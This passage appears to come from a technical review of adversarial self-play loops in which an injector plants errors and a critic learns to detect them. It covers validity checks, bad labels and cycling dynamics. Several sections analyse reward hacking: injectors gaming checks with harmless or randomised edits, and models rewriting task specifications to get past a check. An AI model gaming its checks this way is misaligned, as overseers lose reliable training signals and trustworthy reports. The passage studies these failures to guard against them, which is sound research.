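This result doesn't settle the matter for critics, because SSR uses one model for both roles. Whatever the repairer learns also changes the injector, so the bugs can get harder as the repairer improves, even without a reward for difficulty. Separate models, like those in SPC, aren't linked this way. SSR also had a different failure, in which simple instructions to insert a bug led to trivial one-line changes. The team fixed this by changing the instructions, not the reward.

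Rewarding the injector for middling difficulty also opens a loophole, which the SSR paper analyses in an appendix. The injector can earn its maximum reward by making the outcome random. It could hide a function in the program that fails with a chosen probability, then scramble the code so thoroughly that no repairer could find it. The solve rate would stay exactly on target whatever the repairer did, and learning would stop. The paper presents this as a theoretical risk that a model is unlikely to discover without understanding how its training works. It recommends keeping the injector close to its original instructions and basing its bugs on a large variety of real code. The equivalent for a critic would be an edit so ambiguous that the critic's verdict is effectively random.

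### Using a teacher to find the useful tasks

A solve rate alone is not enough to distinguish a bug that is slightly too hard from one that is hopeless. *SWE-growth* therefore has both the student, which is the fixer in training, and a frozen teacher, usually a stronger model, attempt the same bugs. In the diagnostic test, the student failed all four attempts on 47 bugs. The teacher solved 17 of these at least once and nine at least twice, so those bugs were within reach of a somewhat better model.

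The method uses the gap between the two models in three steps:

1. If the student fails all four attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least two, the student trains on the teacher's successful repairs.
2. The student then tries the bugs again. If its results are now mixed and its success rate is still below the teacher's, the bug goes into reinforcement learning.
3. The injector earns 1 for a valid bug that ends up in either group and nothing for any other valid bug. It loses up to 1 for an invalid one.

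The first step can make wasted groups useful. In a small test, three of five previously hopeless bugs gave mixed results after 12 updates on the teacher's repairs.

Over the whole run, the student's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1%, and self-play that used the teacher's repairs but not the gap reached 29.9% with roughly the same resources. Scores varied by a little over one percentage point between evaluation runs, so the 1.8-point advantage over the stronger baseline is modest but probably real.

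Much of the benefit seems to come from the mixed results and the teacher's repairs, and less from the gap. When the team trained on every bug with mixed results, regardless of the teacher's success, the student scored 29.9% after one round and 31.0% after two. Selecting by the gap gave 30.2% and 31.7%, but these differences are smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. Training on bugs that the student solved more often than the teacher gave clearly lower scores, 28.1% and 29.8%.

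Training the injector on this reward made its bugs easier. The share that the student solved on all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, and the teacher's share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. The number of bugs with mixed results hardly changed, from ten to nine, but the teacher beat the student on all nine, compared with six of the ten before training. These samples are small, since the percentages imply only about two dozen bugs per injector.

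Making more attempts per bug adds fewer mixed groups than the formula suggests. With the models and bugs held fixed, going from four attempts to eight raised the share of mixed groups from 49.4% to 55.3%. If all the bugs had been equally hard, the share would have risen to about 75%. The student's final score was only 0.3 points higher with eight attempts.

An injector-critic loop could use a teacher in the same way, with a stronger critic showing which missed errors are worth practising on. But a developer who already has a stronger critic has less reason to train another, unless the aim is a cheaper model. *SWE-growth* also tested a weaker teacher, which solved 192 of the 731 benchmark tasks, compared with 199 for the untrained student. The student still improved, from 195 to 208 of the 688 tasks that all the models completed. A teacher may therefore only need to be good at different things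 from the student.

### Scoring more than the verdict

*Hide and Seek with LLMs* gives the injector and the diagnoser something to learn from even when every verdict is the same. Qwen3-4B plays both roles. The injector writes a wrong solution to a maths problem from scratch instead of altering a correct one, and the diagnoser decides whether the solution contains an error and explains it. A separate model, which does not train, then uses the diagnosis to try to correct the solution. The team describe the success of these corrections as a signal that balances the subtlety of the errors against the accuracy of the diagnosis.

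Their formula combines a main reward *a* with a secondary reward *b*, as max(*a*, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4*b*), and they nest it several times. If every output has the right format and length, it gives these payoffs:

| Diagnoser's verdict on a wrong solution | Correction | Injector earns | Diagnoser earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the error | Fails | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Misses the error | Succeeds | 0.83 | 0.05 |
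| Finds the error | Fails | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Finds the error | Succeeds | 0.61 | 1.00 |

If the diagnoser finds the error in all eight of its attempts, a plain reward of +1 or −1 would be the same for each, and the diagnoser would learn nothing from the group. Here, some of the diagnoses may lead to a successful correction and others may not, so the rewards still differ and both sides can learn. The minimum of 0.05 also keeps the rewards different for a diagnoser that always fails. Its rewards of 0.03 and 0.05 are tiny, but GRPO divides by their spread, which turns the difference into a full-sized update. A losing model may then learn mostly from secondary differences. For example, if the corrections all turn out the same way, the diagnoses may differ only in format or length.

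However, the correction signal rewards each side for beating the other, as the verdict does, so it does not steer the game towards an even contest. The team even chose the final checkpoint by the lowest rate of successful correction, which favours the point in training when the injector is furthest ahead.

Their injector did produce harder errors. Five models tried to diagnose and correct its solutions, and on average they failed 56% of the time, compared with 39% for an injector trained against a separate scoring model and 27% for one trained without an opponent. None of these comparisons removes only the correction signal, so they test the method as a whole. The diagnoser also sees the reference answer, which makes its task much easier than a critic's and could let it earn rewards by passing the answer to the model that makes the correction.

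## When the injector wins with edits that are not errors

An evenly matched contest is useful only if the injector wins with real errors. The validity check that decides which edits count as errors can be wrong. In the die problem, the chance of a 2 on the second roll is 2/9. Suppose the injector changes the step to give the chance of *not* rolling a 2, which is 7/9. The new step is true, but a program that compares it with the reference value could label it an error. The critic correctly approves the step, but under APRM's rewards it then earns −1 instead of +1, and the injector earns +1 instead of −1. This trains the critic to reject correct steps and the injector to write more edits like this one.

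Ambiguous edits do similar damage. If a step is right on one reading of the problem and wrong on another, the label depends on which reading the check uses, and the critic can lose even when its verdict is reasonable.

### A few bad labels can make up most of the wins

Suppose 100 edits pass the check as errors, but 10 of them are harmless. If the critic catches 90% of the 90 real errors, it misses nine. It also correctly approves the 10 harmless edits, but the loop records each approval as a miss. The injector therefore has 19 wins, of which 10 (53%) are invalid.

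More generally, if a share *h* of the passing edits are harmless, and the critic approves all of those and misses a share *m* of the real errors, the invalid share of the wins is

$$\frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,m}$$

| Critic's miss rate on real errors | 2% of passing edits harmless | 5% harmless | 10% harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 9% | 21% | 36% |
| 10% | 17% | 34% | 53% |
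| 5% | 29% | 51% | 69% |

The problem gets worse as the critic gets better. A perfect critic would still lose 10 contests in 100 at the right-hand edge of the table, and each loss would penalize it for a correct verdict. The losses would look as if the critic kept missing very subtle errors. The injector's 13.2% win rate in SPC's lopsided second round is low enough to be vulnerable to this problem. If one passing edit in ten had been harmless, about three quarters of the injector's wins could have been invalid.

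SPC's sampling would make the problem worse. At the start, only about one edit in 23 both passed the check and fooled the critic, but Chen and colleagues filled a third of the injector's training set with these edits. In the worked example, more than half of that third would teach the injector to make harmless edits.

Whether the injector turns to harmless edits depends on the payoffs. Suppose some kind of harmless edit passes the check with probability *q*, and the critic always approves it. With SPC's rewards of +1 and −1, this edit is worth 2*q* − 1 on average. A real error that always passes the check and fools the critic with probability *w* is worth 2*w* − 1. The harmless edit pays better whenever *q* is greater than *w*. Against a critic that misses 13.2% of real errors, a trick that gets past the check one time in seven is already the better choice. (The rebalanced training set shifts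 the exact threshold.)

APRM's payoffs resist this better, because the injector loses nothing when an error is caught and loses a point when an edit fails. A harmless edit still scores 2*q* − 1 on average, but a real error scores *w*, so the harmless edit is the better choice only if it succeeds more than (1 + *w*)/2 of the time, or 55% when *w* is 10%. The outcome in both systems depends on the check's weakest spot, not its average accuracy, because reinforcement learning will favour whichever kind of edit gets through most often.

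APRM also compares favourably on the critic's side. Edits that fail its check still go to the critic, labelled "correct", so the critic does best to reject a kind of harmless edit only if the check mislabels it more than half the time. In SPC, failed edits never reach the critic, so every harmless edit it receives has the wrong label, and it learns to approve sound work only from the untouched steps in the mixture.

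### Solving the problem again from the edited step

To check an edited step, SPC tests only whether the solver that wrote the solution succeeds in at least 75% of *N* attempts from the original step and in none of *N* attempts from the edited one. It does not ask a model whether the step is right, because Chen and colleagues considered such judgements biased.

This measures whether a step helps a solver, which is not quite the same as whether the step is true. The examples in SPC's list of error types even include "incomplete solution" and "introduction of irrelevant inequality", and an irrelevant inequality may be correct. About 90% of the training data came from problems that the solver got right in only one or two of its first four attempts. If the injector replaces a helpful step with one that adds nothing, the solver may be little better off than when it started, and it could easily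 fail every time.

The chance of that is (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the solver's true success rate after the edit:

| Solver's true success rate after the edit | Edit passes with *N* = 4 | Edit passes with *N* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (a simple rewording) | 0.4% | almost never |
| 25% (a true but empty step, on a hard problem) | 32% | 1% |
| 5% (a true but misleading step) | 81% | 44% |

Simple rewordings are therefore not much of a threat, and extra attempts soon remove the empty steps. Misleading steps remain a problem because an injector could learn to write true statements that lead a seven-billion-parameter solver into a dead end, and a good critic would lose points for approving them.

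An ablation in the SPC paper shows what happens when the injector isn't penalized for failed edits. Chen and colleagues normally include edits that don't defeat the solver among the injector's bad examples. When they left these out and trained only on edits that defeated the solver, the share of the injector's edits that did so fell to 12.1%, from 21.5% before any self-play. Its win rate against the first critic was 19.6%, compared with 32.5% for the injector trained normally. Multiplying 12.1% by 19.6% gives the share of its edits that both defeated the solver and fooled the critic, about 2.4%, which is roughly half the untrained injector's rate.

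The check still worked in this experiment, so harmless edits could not earn a reward. The injector still made more of them, probably because gentler edits fool the critic more often and nothing penalised the injector for making edits too gentle to be errors. But its win rate on valid errors didn't improve either, so the change may just have made the training data worse. The result supports penalising failed edits, but it doesn't show how a loop behaves when the check lets some harmless edits through.

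### Comparing the edit with a reference

APRM's rule-based program begins with limits on how far the altered step may stray from the reference:

- The new step must be between half and twice as long as the original.
- The similarity of the two texts, measured by comparing their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), must lie between 0.5 and 0.9.
- The step can't be an exact copy, and the edit distance, as a fraction of length, can be at most 0.35.

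The program then looks for evidence of an error. It simplifies both steps to see whether they are algebraically equal, and evaluates them at test points to see if they differ by more than 10⁻⁶. It also checks for illegal operations such as division by zero, theorems applied where their conditions fail, and inconsistent units. In its structural tests, it compares the numbers, names and operators in the two steps, whose overlap must be between 0.5 and 0.95, and checks whether any symbol has changed its role.

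It isn't clear how these tests combine. Read literally, the formula that Juneja and colleagues give counts a step as wrong only if every test finds a fault. The unweighted average in the die problem would then not count, because it involves no units and no division by zero. The actual program presumably requires fewer faults. A rule that needs only one fault would count far more harmless edits as errors than a rule that needs all seven.

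If one fault is enough, the injector can game the check by writing something true that differs from the reference. The 7/9 step does this by changing a word or two and a number. A step that takes a valid alternative route and reaches a different intermediate value would do the same. The limits on length and similarity keep such edits close to the original, but they don't ensure that the edits are false.

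A reference does let the program catch errors that SPC's check would miss. In one example from Juneja and colleagues, a solver evaluates (*x*⁵ − 1)/(*x* − 1) at *x* = 1 by cancelling the common factor, and gets 5. The step is invalid because it divides by zero, but 5 is the answer the problem expects. A solver continuing from this step would still reach 5, so SPC's check would not detect the error. APRM's program tests for this kind of fault, and the trained critic flagged the step.

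### Relying on disagreement between models

Many tasks have neither a reference solution nor a final answer to test. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a second model as the check in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers as human raters would, so it judges quality as well as correctness. They trained an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and another reward model scored very low. They kept an answer if the target's score was above average for the prompt and the disagreement between the two models was more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal. They then trained the target on these answers as examples of bad work, without any human labels.

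Disagreement was informative only when it was large. In a simulation where a third reward model stood in for the truth, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with it on the attacker's answers (−0.70). Without the filter at 1.96, the attacks' success rate in the simulation fell from 93% to 73%.

With real reward models, human judges confirmed 100% of the attacks on one target, 83% on another and 79% on the third, from 50 samples each. If the remaining fifth of the answers on the third target were not really worse, a critic trained on them would face twice the rate of bad labels in the worked example above. Language models were poor substitutes for the human judges. On the target where people confirmed 83% of the attacks, one model confirmed 71% and another only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks fooled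 these language models as well as the reward models.

An injector could exploit this kind of check by finding good work that the second model scores low. The attacker's reward encourages this, because it weights the second model's score eight to twelve times as heavily as the target's. With equal weights, the attacks worked only 16% of the time. One target gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Raters may well mark such answers down, but removing punctuation is a harmless edit for a critic that judges only correctness.

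Real errors get through unnoticed when both models make the same mistake, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) demonstrate this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to read "at most *n*" as "fewer than *n*". The model then wrote programming tasks, and its own programs were run to produce the answer keys. All 431 tasks that they could test at the start had the misreading in their answer keys. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time, compared with 23% to 58% when the keys came from programs written by the model as it was before fine-tuning.

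This is close to true by construction, as Chauhan and colleagues point out, and the better keys came from a model known to be free of the mistake. But it is a warning for any loop that uses the same base model for its injector and its validity check. Running a program shows exactly what it does, but not whether that is what it should do.

Even an independent check can fail. When the team asked the models for a particular kind of test case, the models often changed the written specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". Under that wording the misreading is correct, so an independent check passes it. An injector that can alter a problem's wording as well as its solution can get past the check in the same way.

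### What happens to a loop without a filter

None of these experiments turns off the check while leaving the rest of an injector-critic loop running. The closest evidence comes from *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), in which one four-billion-parameter model played both a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. The proposer wrote a short Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the output. The proposer received more reward when the solver failed, much as an injector does when the critic fails.

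Pu and colleagues trained with and without a strict filter, which admitted a task to the training pool only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. Without it, any proposal with a readable format went in. They also varied the source of the rewards. The solver's reward could depend on the executed output or on how many of its 16 attempts agreed with each other. The proposer's reward could depend on how the solver's answers compared with the executed output or with the output the proposer had claimed. They tested seven combinations, first on Python and then on a twin task, a tiny language in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer.

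| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python task (0.14 before training) | Twin task (0.53 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Executed output | Executed output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Executed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| None | Executed output | Executed output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| None | Claimed output | Executed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
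| None | Executed output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| None | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the reward. When the solver's reward depended on agreement, the unfiltered runs collapsed because its 16 attempts converged on the same answer, whether or not it was right. When the reward used the executed output, they collapsed because the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on things like random hash order or how decimals are displayed, so the "right" answer was partly luck. The twin language has no such programs, and there the runs with executed rewards stayed near their starting accuracy even without a filter, though they didn't clearly learn. Each score comes from 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.04.

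The solver with executed rewards is the better guide to a critic's behavior, since both get their rewards from an outside label rather than from agreement with themselves. The danger for that solver came from ambiguous tasks. Steps in a mathematical argument and changes to real software are closer in ambiguity to Python than to the twin language, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a step or change is wrong.

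Other parts of the result don't apply to critics. The solver produces an answer, whereas the critic only judges one, so the critic can't converge on an arbitrary output in the same way. Its equivalent of collapse would be to reject nearly everything, which the unedited steps in its training data discourage. Bad labels from an unstable program add noise in no particular direction, but a harmless edit labelled "error" always pushes the critic towards rejection. A small number of bad labels could therefore harm a critic more than a solver, though no one has tested this.

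Pu and colleagues tested how leaks affect the solver by letting through a fixed fraction of the tasks that had failed the filter, using the version with agreement rewards and claimed outputs. With 5% let through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on separate test problems had hardly changed (0.674 to 0.668). Test accuracy was still 0.651 with 20% let through, but it fell to 0.004 with 40%.

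In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. This seems to conflict with the first result, in which a 5% leak from the start did almost no harm. Either late leaks are worse or single runs vary a lot, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight. The broad pattern is more convincing. Pu and colleagues contrast it with work on fixed sets of tasks, where training with up to 15% of the labels wrong recovered most of the performance of clean training. In a loop, bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next.

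### What a strict check throws away

A stricter check removes more of these edits, but it also removes real errors that it can't confirm. SPC's rule discards any error from which the solver recovers even once. If the solver recovers a quarter of the time, the error has a 32% chance of passing with four attempts and a 1% chance with 16. The true but empty step has the same odds because the check measures only the solver's success rate, so adding attempts filters out both.

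The lost errors are often subtle. Juneja and colleagues describe a solver that tries to prove a true inequality by applying Jensen's inequality to a function that isn't concave over the whole range, which makes the proof invalid. Neither re-solving the problem nor comparing the final expressions would expose the fault. If a loop used only one of these checks, its critic would get no practice on such errors, which is one way error types can disappear from training.

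Software tests have the same blind spot. *SWE-growth* accepts a bug only if the original program runs and passes the target tests, the edit applies cleanly, and those tests then fail while other designated tests still pass. If the tests are reliable, harmless edits rarely pass this check. But it also rejects bugs that no test covers, which are the ones a human team most needs a critic to find. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* requires each bug to break a minimum number of tests, and raising that minimum would exclude the narrowest bugs. The injector in that system also works out how to run the tests and writes the code that reads their results, so it has some control over the check.

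How the loop treats unconfirmed edits matters as much as the threshold. SPC keeps them out of the critic's training but uses them as negative examples for the injector, which discourages subtle errors along with harmless edits. APRM labels an unconfirmed error "correct", so a critic that catches it earns −1. Leaving uncertain cases out of both models' training would avoid these penalties but require more attempts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) similarly excludes uncertain cases when training a validator for a model that searches solutions for errors. Rewarding that model for finding more errors also leads it to report imaginary and trivial ones, so the validator learns to pick out the errors that invalidate a solution. Which errors are trivial depends on the task, since a gap that is acceptable in a proof sketch could cause an accident in working software.

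Checking the wins more carefully than the other edits can also limit the damage. In the worked example, a reviewer who read 50 random passing edits would find about five harmless ones, compared with about 26 in 50 random wins. A slower second check could therefore be limited to the 19 wins in each 100 edits. If it removed 80% of the harmless edits and wrongly removed 10% of the real errors, the invalid share of the wins would fall from 53% to 20%. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which may not be true if both are built on the same model.

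A check can also be strict and still keep subtle errors if it uses information the critic lacks. SWE-RL confirms a bug with the full test suite, then weakens the tests before the repairer starts work, which imitates a bug that the existing tests would have missed. A critic could train the same way, on bugs confirmed by tests it never sees.

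## Why the two sides can chase each other between error types

A sound validity check ensures that the injector wins only with real errors, but it doesn't ensure that the critic keeps learning anything new from them. Suppose the critic gets good at spotting arithmetic slips, so the injector switches to gaps in logic. The critic then practises on those and loses some of its skill with arithmetic, so the injector goes back to arithmetic slips. Neither model has improved, even though each responded sensibly to the other at every step.

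### A game with two error types

The injector and critic can chase each other between error types even in a model with only two variables. The injector always plants a real error, which is arithmetic with probability *q* and logical otherwise. The critic looks for arithmetic errors with probability *r* and for logical ones otherwise, and it catches only the kind it looks for. It therefore catches the error with probability *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), and the injector wins the rest of the time.

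The algebra is simpler if both numbers are measured from an even split, with *a* = *q* − 1/2 and *b* = *r* − 1/2. The injector's win rate is then

$$1 - \left[\left(\tfrac12 + a\right)\left(\tfrac12 + b\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - a\right)\left(\tfrac12 - b\right)\right] = \tfrac12 - 2ab$$

The injector does well when *a* and *b* have opposite signs, because it then favours the type the critic is neglecting. The only Nash equilibrium is *a* = *b* = 0. But if the injector splits its errors evenly, the critic catches half of them whatever it looks for, so nothing pulls the critic back to an even split.

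Now let both sides learn. Each moves its own number in the direction that raises its own payoff. The slope of the win rate with respect to *a* is −2*b*, and the slope of the critic's catch rate with respect to *b* is 2*a*. If both update at once with step size *h*, the new values are

$$a' = a - 2hb, \qquad b' = b + 2ha$$

To see where this leads, take the squared distance from the equilibrium after the step:

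$$a'^2 + b'^2 = (a^2 - 4hab + 4h^2b^2) + (b^2 + 4hab + 4h^2a^2) = (1 + 4h^2)(a^2 + b^2)$$

The distance grows by a factor of √(1 + 4*h*²) at every step, however small *h* is. Each step also turns the point (*a*, *b*) around the equilibrium by arctan(2*h*). With *h* = 0.05, the angle is about 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes about 63 steps, during which the distance grows by about 37%. The table shows one turn, starting with 70% of the errors being arithmetic and the critic splitting its attention evenly.

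| Step | Injector's errors that are arithmetic | Critic's checks that look for arithmetic | Injector's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 65% | 65% | 46% |
| 16 | 49% | 72% | 50% |
| 24 | 34% | 65% | 55% |
| 32 | 27% | 49% | 49% |
| 39 | 32% | 34% | 44% |
| 47 | 49% | 25% | 50% |
| 55 | 68% | 31% | 57% |
| 63 | 77% | 50% | 50% |

The win rate averages 50.3% over the 63 steps and stays between 44% and 57%. A team measuring it on 100 valid errors at a time could easily mistake the swings for noise. Meanwhile, the injector's share of arithmetic errors falls from 70% to 27%, then rises to 77%.

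The critic runs a quarter of a cycle behind the injector. At step 16 the injector has returned to an even split, but the critic is then most focused on arithmetic, so the injector keeps shifting towards logical errors and overshoots the even split. After about 184 steps, or three cycles, the swings are so wide that the injector uses almost only one error type at each extreme. The swings stop growing because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but the cycling continues.

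Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. With *h* = 0.01, a turn takes about 314 steps and adds about 6.5% to the distance from the center. As the step size approaches zero, the spiral approaches a closed circle.

Taking turns helps a little more. In the two-type game with *h* = 0.05, APRM's schedule of five updates for each model in turn stops the outward spiral, but the two sides still go round, completing a loop in about 12 rounds of five updates each. (APRM also has a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and optimistic updates, which the game leaves out.)

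### What the theory proves, and under which conditions

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) defines an even simpler example of this rotation, the Dirac-GAN. The real data are always the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number *θ*. The discriminator gives a number *x* the score *ψx*, so each network has one parameter. The generator is trained to lower *f*(*ψθ*) + *f*(0) and the discriminator to raise it, where *f* depends on the type of GAN. If *f*(*t*) = 2*t*, this is the two-type game with *θ* in place of *a* and *ψ* in place of *b*.

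Mescheder and colleagues proved three things about it:

- With infinitely small steps, *θ*² + *ψ*² stays constant, so the parameters circle the equilibrium and never reach it.
- If both networks update at once, the distance from the equilibrium grows at every learning rate. Near the equilibrium the factor per step is √(1 + *h*²*f*′(0)²), which becomes the factor derived above when *f*′(0) = 2.
- If the networks take turns, the update neither shrinks nor enlarges small deviations, as long as the steps are not too large. In their experiments the parameters then went round in stable cycles.

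The two sides can chase each other because of the overshoot shown in the table. When the generator reaches the right answer, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes the generator past it. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) repeated the analysis for a newer GAN objective and found the same gradient field, so training with that objective also circles forever without regularisation.

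This counterexample shows that GAN training can fail to converge, not that it always does. The instability occurs only when the real data occupy a thin slice of the space of possible samples. Other researchers had already proved that training converges near the equilibrium when the data spread over the whole space, given some further conditions.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a more general result that fits an injector and a critic better because its players choose from a list of options. Each player keeps a running total of what every option would have scored so far. It then plays the mix that maximises this total minus a regularisation term, which stops it from jumping straight to the option with the highest total. Special cases include versions of gradient ascent and of multiplicative weights, a common rule that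 gives more weight to options that score well.

Under this kind of learning, almost every run comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. The proof first shows that the dynamics preserve volume, so a cloud of starting points can never shrink to a single point. It then shows that a certain quantity stays constant along each run, which keeps the run from drifting off to infinity. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) interprets that quantity as an energy that corresponds to the players' total distance from the equilibrium. A frictionless pendulum keeps swinging for a similar reason, because its energy is also conserved.

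The theorem requires two players with exactly opposed payoffs, continuous time, and an interior equilibrium, which is one where both players use all of their options. When the equilibrium leaves some options out, play first settles on the options in it and then cycles among those. Play converges completely only if there is a single equilibrium in which each player sticks to one option.

The two-type game cycles even though its rewards are exact opposites. Juneja and colleagues also name cycling as a risk for APRM, but they attribute it to the two models' rewards not being exact opposites. These general-sum rewards don't put APRM outside the theorem. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that recurrence still occurs if one player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, and on real errors APRM's payoffs differ from exact opposites only in these ways.

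APRM's KL penalty could put it outside the theorem. In the theorem, regularisation only governs how accumulated payoffs turn into a mix. APRM's penalty is part of the payoff and pulls each model back towards its starting behaviour at every update, which can damp the rotation. Juneja and colleagues' convergence proof depends on this, although they state in a footnote that they don't claim training finds the equilibrium.

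The theorem also explains why averages look reassuring even while the players keep cycling. In the long run, a player who learns this way does about as well as the best fixed mix would have done, and in a zero-sum game the two players' average behaviour approaches the equilibrium.

### Would a real critic forget?

The two-type game makes two assumptions that may not hold in a real training loop. The first is that the critic has limited attention, so it can look for only one kind of error at a time. The second is that the two kinds trade off, so the critic loses as much accuracy on logic errors as it gains on arithmetic errors.

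If the critic checks both the arithmetic and the logic of a step, as a large language model may be able to, the injector gains nothing by switching between error types. The game can be extended to show how good the critic has to be for this to hold.

Suppose first that the critic still favours one type but catches a share *s* of the errors it isn't looking for. The injector's win rate becomes (1 − *s*)(1/2 − 2*ab*), and both updates shrink by the factor 1 − *s*. At *s* = 90%, with *h* = 0.05, a full turn takes about 628 steps instead of 63, and the distance grows by only 3% per turn. The injector wins only about 5% of the time, so overpowering would become a problem long before anyone noticed a cycle.

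The chase can end if the critic has a third option, a general check that catches a share *c* of each error type. For example, if a specialised check catches 90% of the type it looks for and 30% of the other, it averages 60% against an even mix of errors. If *c* is above 60%, the general check is the critic's only equilibrium strategy, and by the theorem for games without an interior equilibrium, the critic converges to it and the chase ends. If *c* is below 60%, the critic stops using the general check and the two specialised checks cycle as before. So the critic can end the chase without catching every error, as long as spreading its attention works better than guessing which type is coming.

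That seems easy for a critic that can reason at length, since it can check for error types one by one. The published critics have less room to do so. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite long critiques into brief, standardised ones, then trained their critic to imitate them. APRM's critic returns only "correct" or "incorrect".

Even a critic with plenty of time may face a trade-off, because it also has to approve correct work. A critic that objects to every skipped justification will catch more logical gaps, but it will also reject correct steps that are terse. If training punishes false alarms, the critic can raise only a limited number of them, so allowing more for one error type leaves fewer for the rest. Scale helps less with this trade-off, because some correct steps look like flawed ones.

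The objection is also about what a critic can learn, but a critic can still forget a skill that it stops practising. If it trains only on the current injector's errors, it isn't rewarded for keeping skills that those errors don't test. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) restarts every model from its base version in each round, so its verifier, which plays a part similar to the critic's, has to relearn everything from that round's data. This design could cause forgetting if the data came only from the latest opponent. Both main injector-critic loops guard against forgetting by keeping earlier data in the critic's training.

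Some evidence from larger systems supports the objection. *GPT-Red*, which starts its attacker and defenders from strong reasoning models, describes its self-play as "healthy and stable". If the attacker had been cycling, it would have lost its advantage against some of the defenders in cross-play, and that almost never happened. This is good evidence against cycling in the attacker, but it is less informative about whether a critic forgets, because the defender's task is to resist manipulation, not to find errors.

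### A question generator that returned to old patterns

The closest published evidence for cycling in language models comes from systems that train on maths problems they write themselves. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an earlier system, R-Zero, in which one model, the generator, writes questions and a second, the solver, trains on them. The solver's most common answer to each question serves as the answer key. The generator's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers match that key, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. The generator loses reward for questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch.

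That penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the generator can reuse an idea from an earlier batch without being penalized. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits by their heads and legs is treated as different from one about vehicles and wheels, even though the same pair of equations solves both.

R-Zero's questions became more repetitive during training, even though the steadily falling penalty suggested growing variety. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question essentially duplicated one of its three closest matches from earlier iterations, and the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Questions within the same iteration also grew more alike.

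The solver also got worse. With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average over seven maths benchmarks fell from 49.1% after three iterations to 42.9% after five, barely above the untrained model's 42.6%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 54.7% to 53.1%. This is consistent with larger models being less prone to the problem, but two sizes are too few to establish it.

R-Diverse makes three changes:

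1. A memory holds a numerical summary of every usable question from earlier iterations, and the generator pays a penalty for resembling them. Half of the penalty depends on the closest earlier question and half on the average similarity to all of them. Each half applies only above a threshold, which is 0.5 for the closest question and 0.25 for the average.
2. Before comparing questions, another model turns each one into a short Python program that solves it, with the names and story removed. Similar programs count as similar questions.
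3. About 30% of the solver's training data in each iteration comes from the memory.

A question with a similarity of 0.9 to the closest earlier question and 0.35 to the average one would receive a penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The highest reward for difficulty is 0.5, so a generator that repeated an old question would lose at least half of the reward it could get.

The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, and the solver kept improving, reaching 52.6% after five iterations with the smaller model and 56.5% with the larger one. The solver also retained what it had learned, as its pass rate on first-iteration questions rose from 47.5% before training to 55.0% after one iteration and 60.5% after five.

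Li and colleagues call the failure in R-Zero "mode cycling", but their measurements show repetition, which isn't necessarily cycling. Cycling requires the generator to leave a pattern and come back to it, but a generator that settled on one pattern and never left would also produce more and more duplicates of earlier questions. The measurements can't distinguish these cases because they pool all earlier iterations into one memory. The growing similarity within each iteration suggests that the generator was at least partly narrowing its range of questions.

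The 84% figure is also probably somewhat inflated. GPT-4o was told to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The memory also grows with every iteration, so a new question's closest match would get closer over time even if the generator never changed. The comparison with R-Diverse is stronger evidence than the absolute numbers, because R-Diverse's share of duplicates fell while its memory grew in the same way. But R-Diverse trains its generator to score low on the same kind of similarity that selects the closest matches, so the judge may have missed some real duplicates.

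The ablations suggest that returning to old patterns explains only part of R-Zero's collapse. When Li and colleagues removed the memory, including the replay of old questions, the smaller model's average dropped from 52.6% to 49.6%. That is only about three of the nearly ten points that separate R-Diverse from R-Zero after five iterations. Removing only the replay lowered the average by 1.4 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to forgetting. Going back to comparing wording instead of programs lowered it by 2.1 points. If cycling across iterations had been the main cause of the collapse, removing the memory should have brought most of it back.

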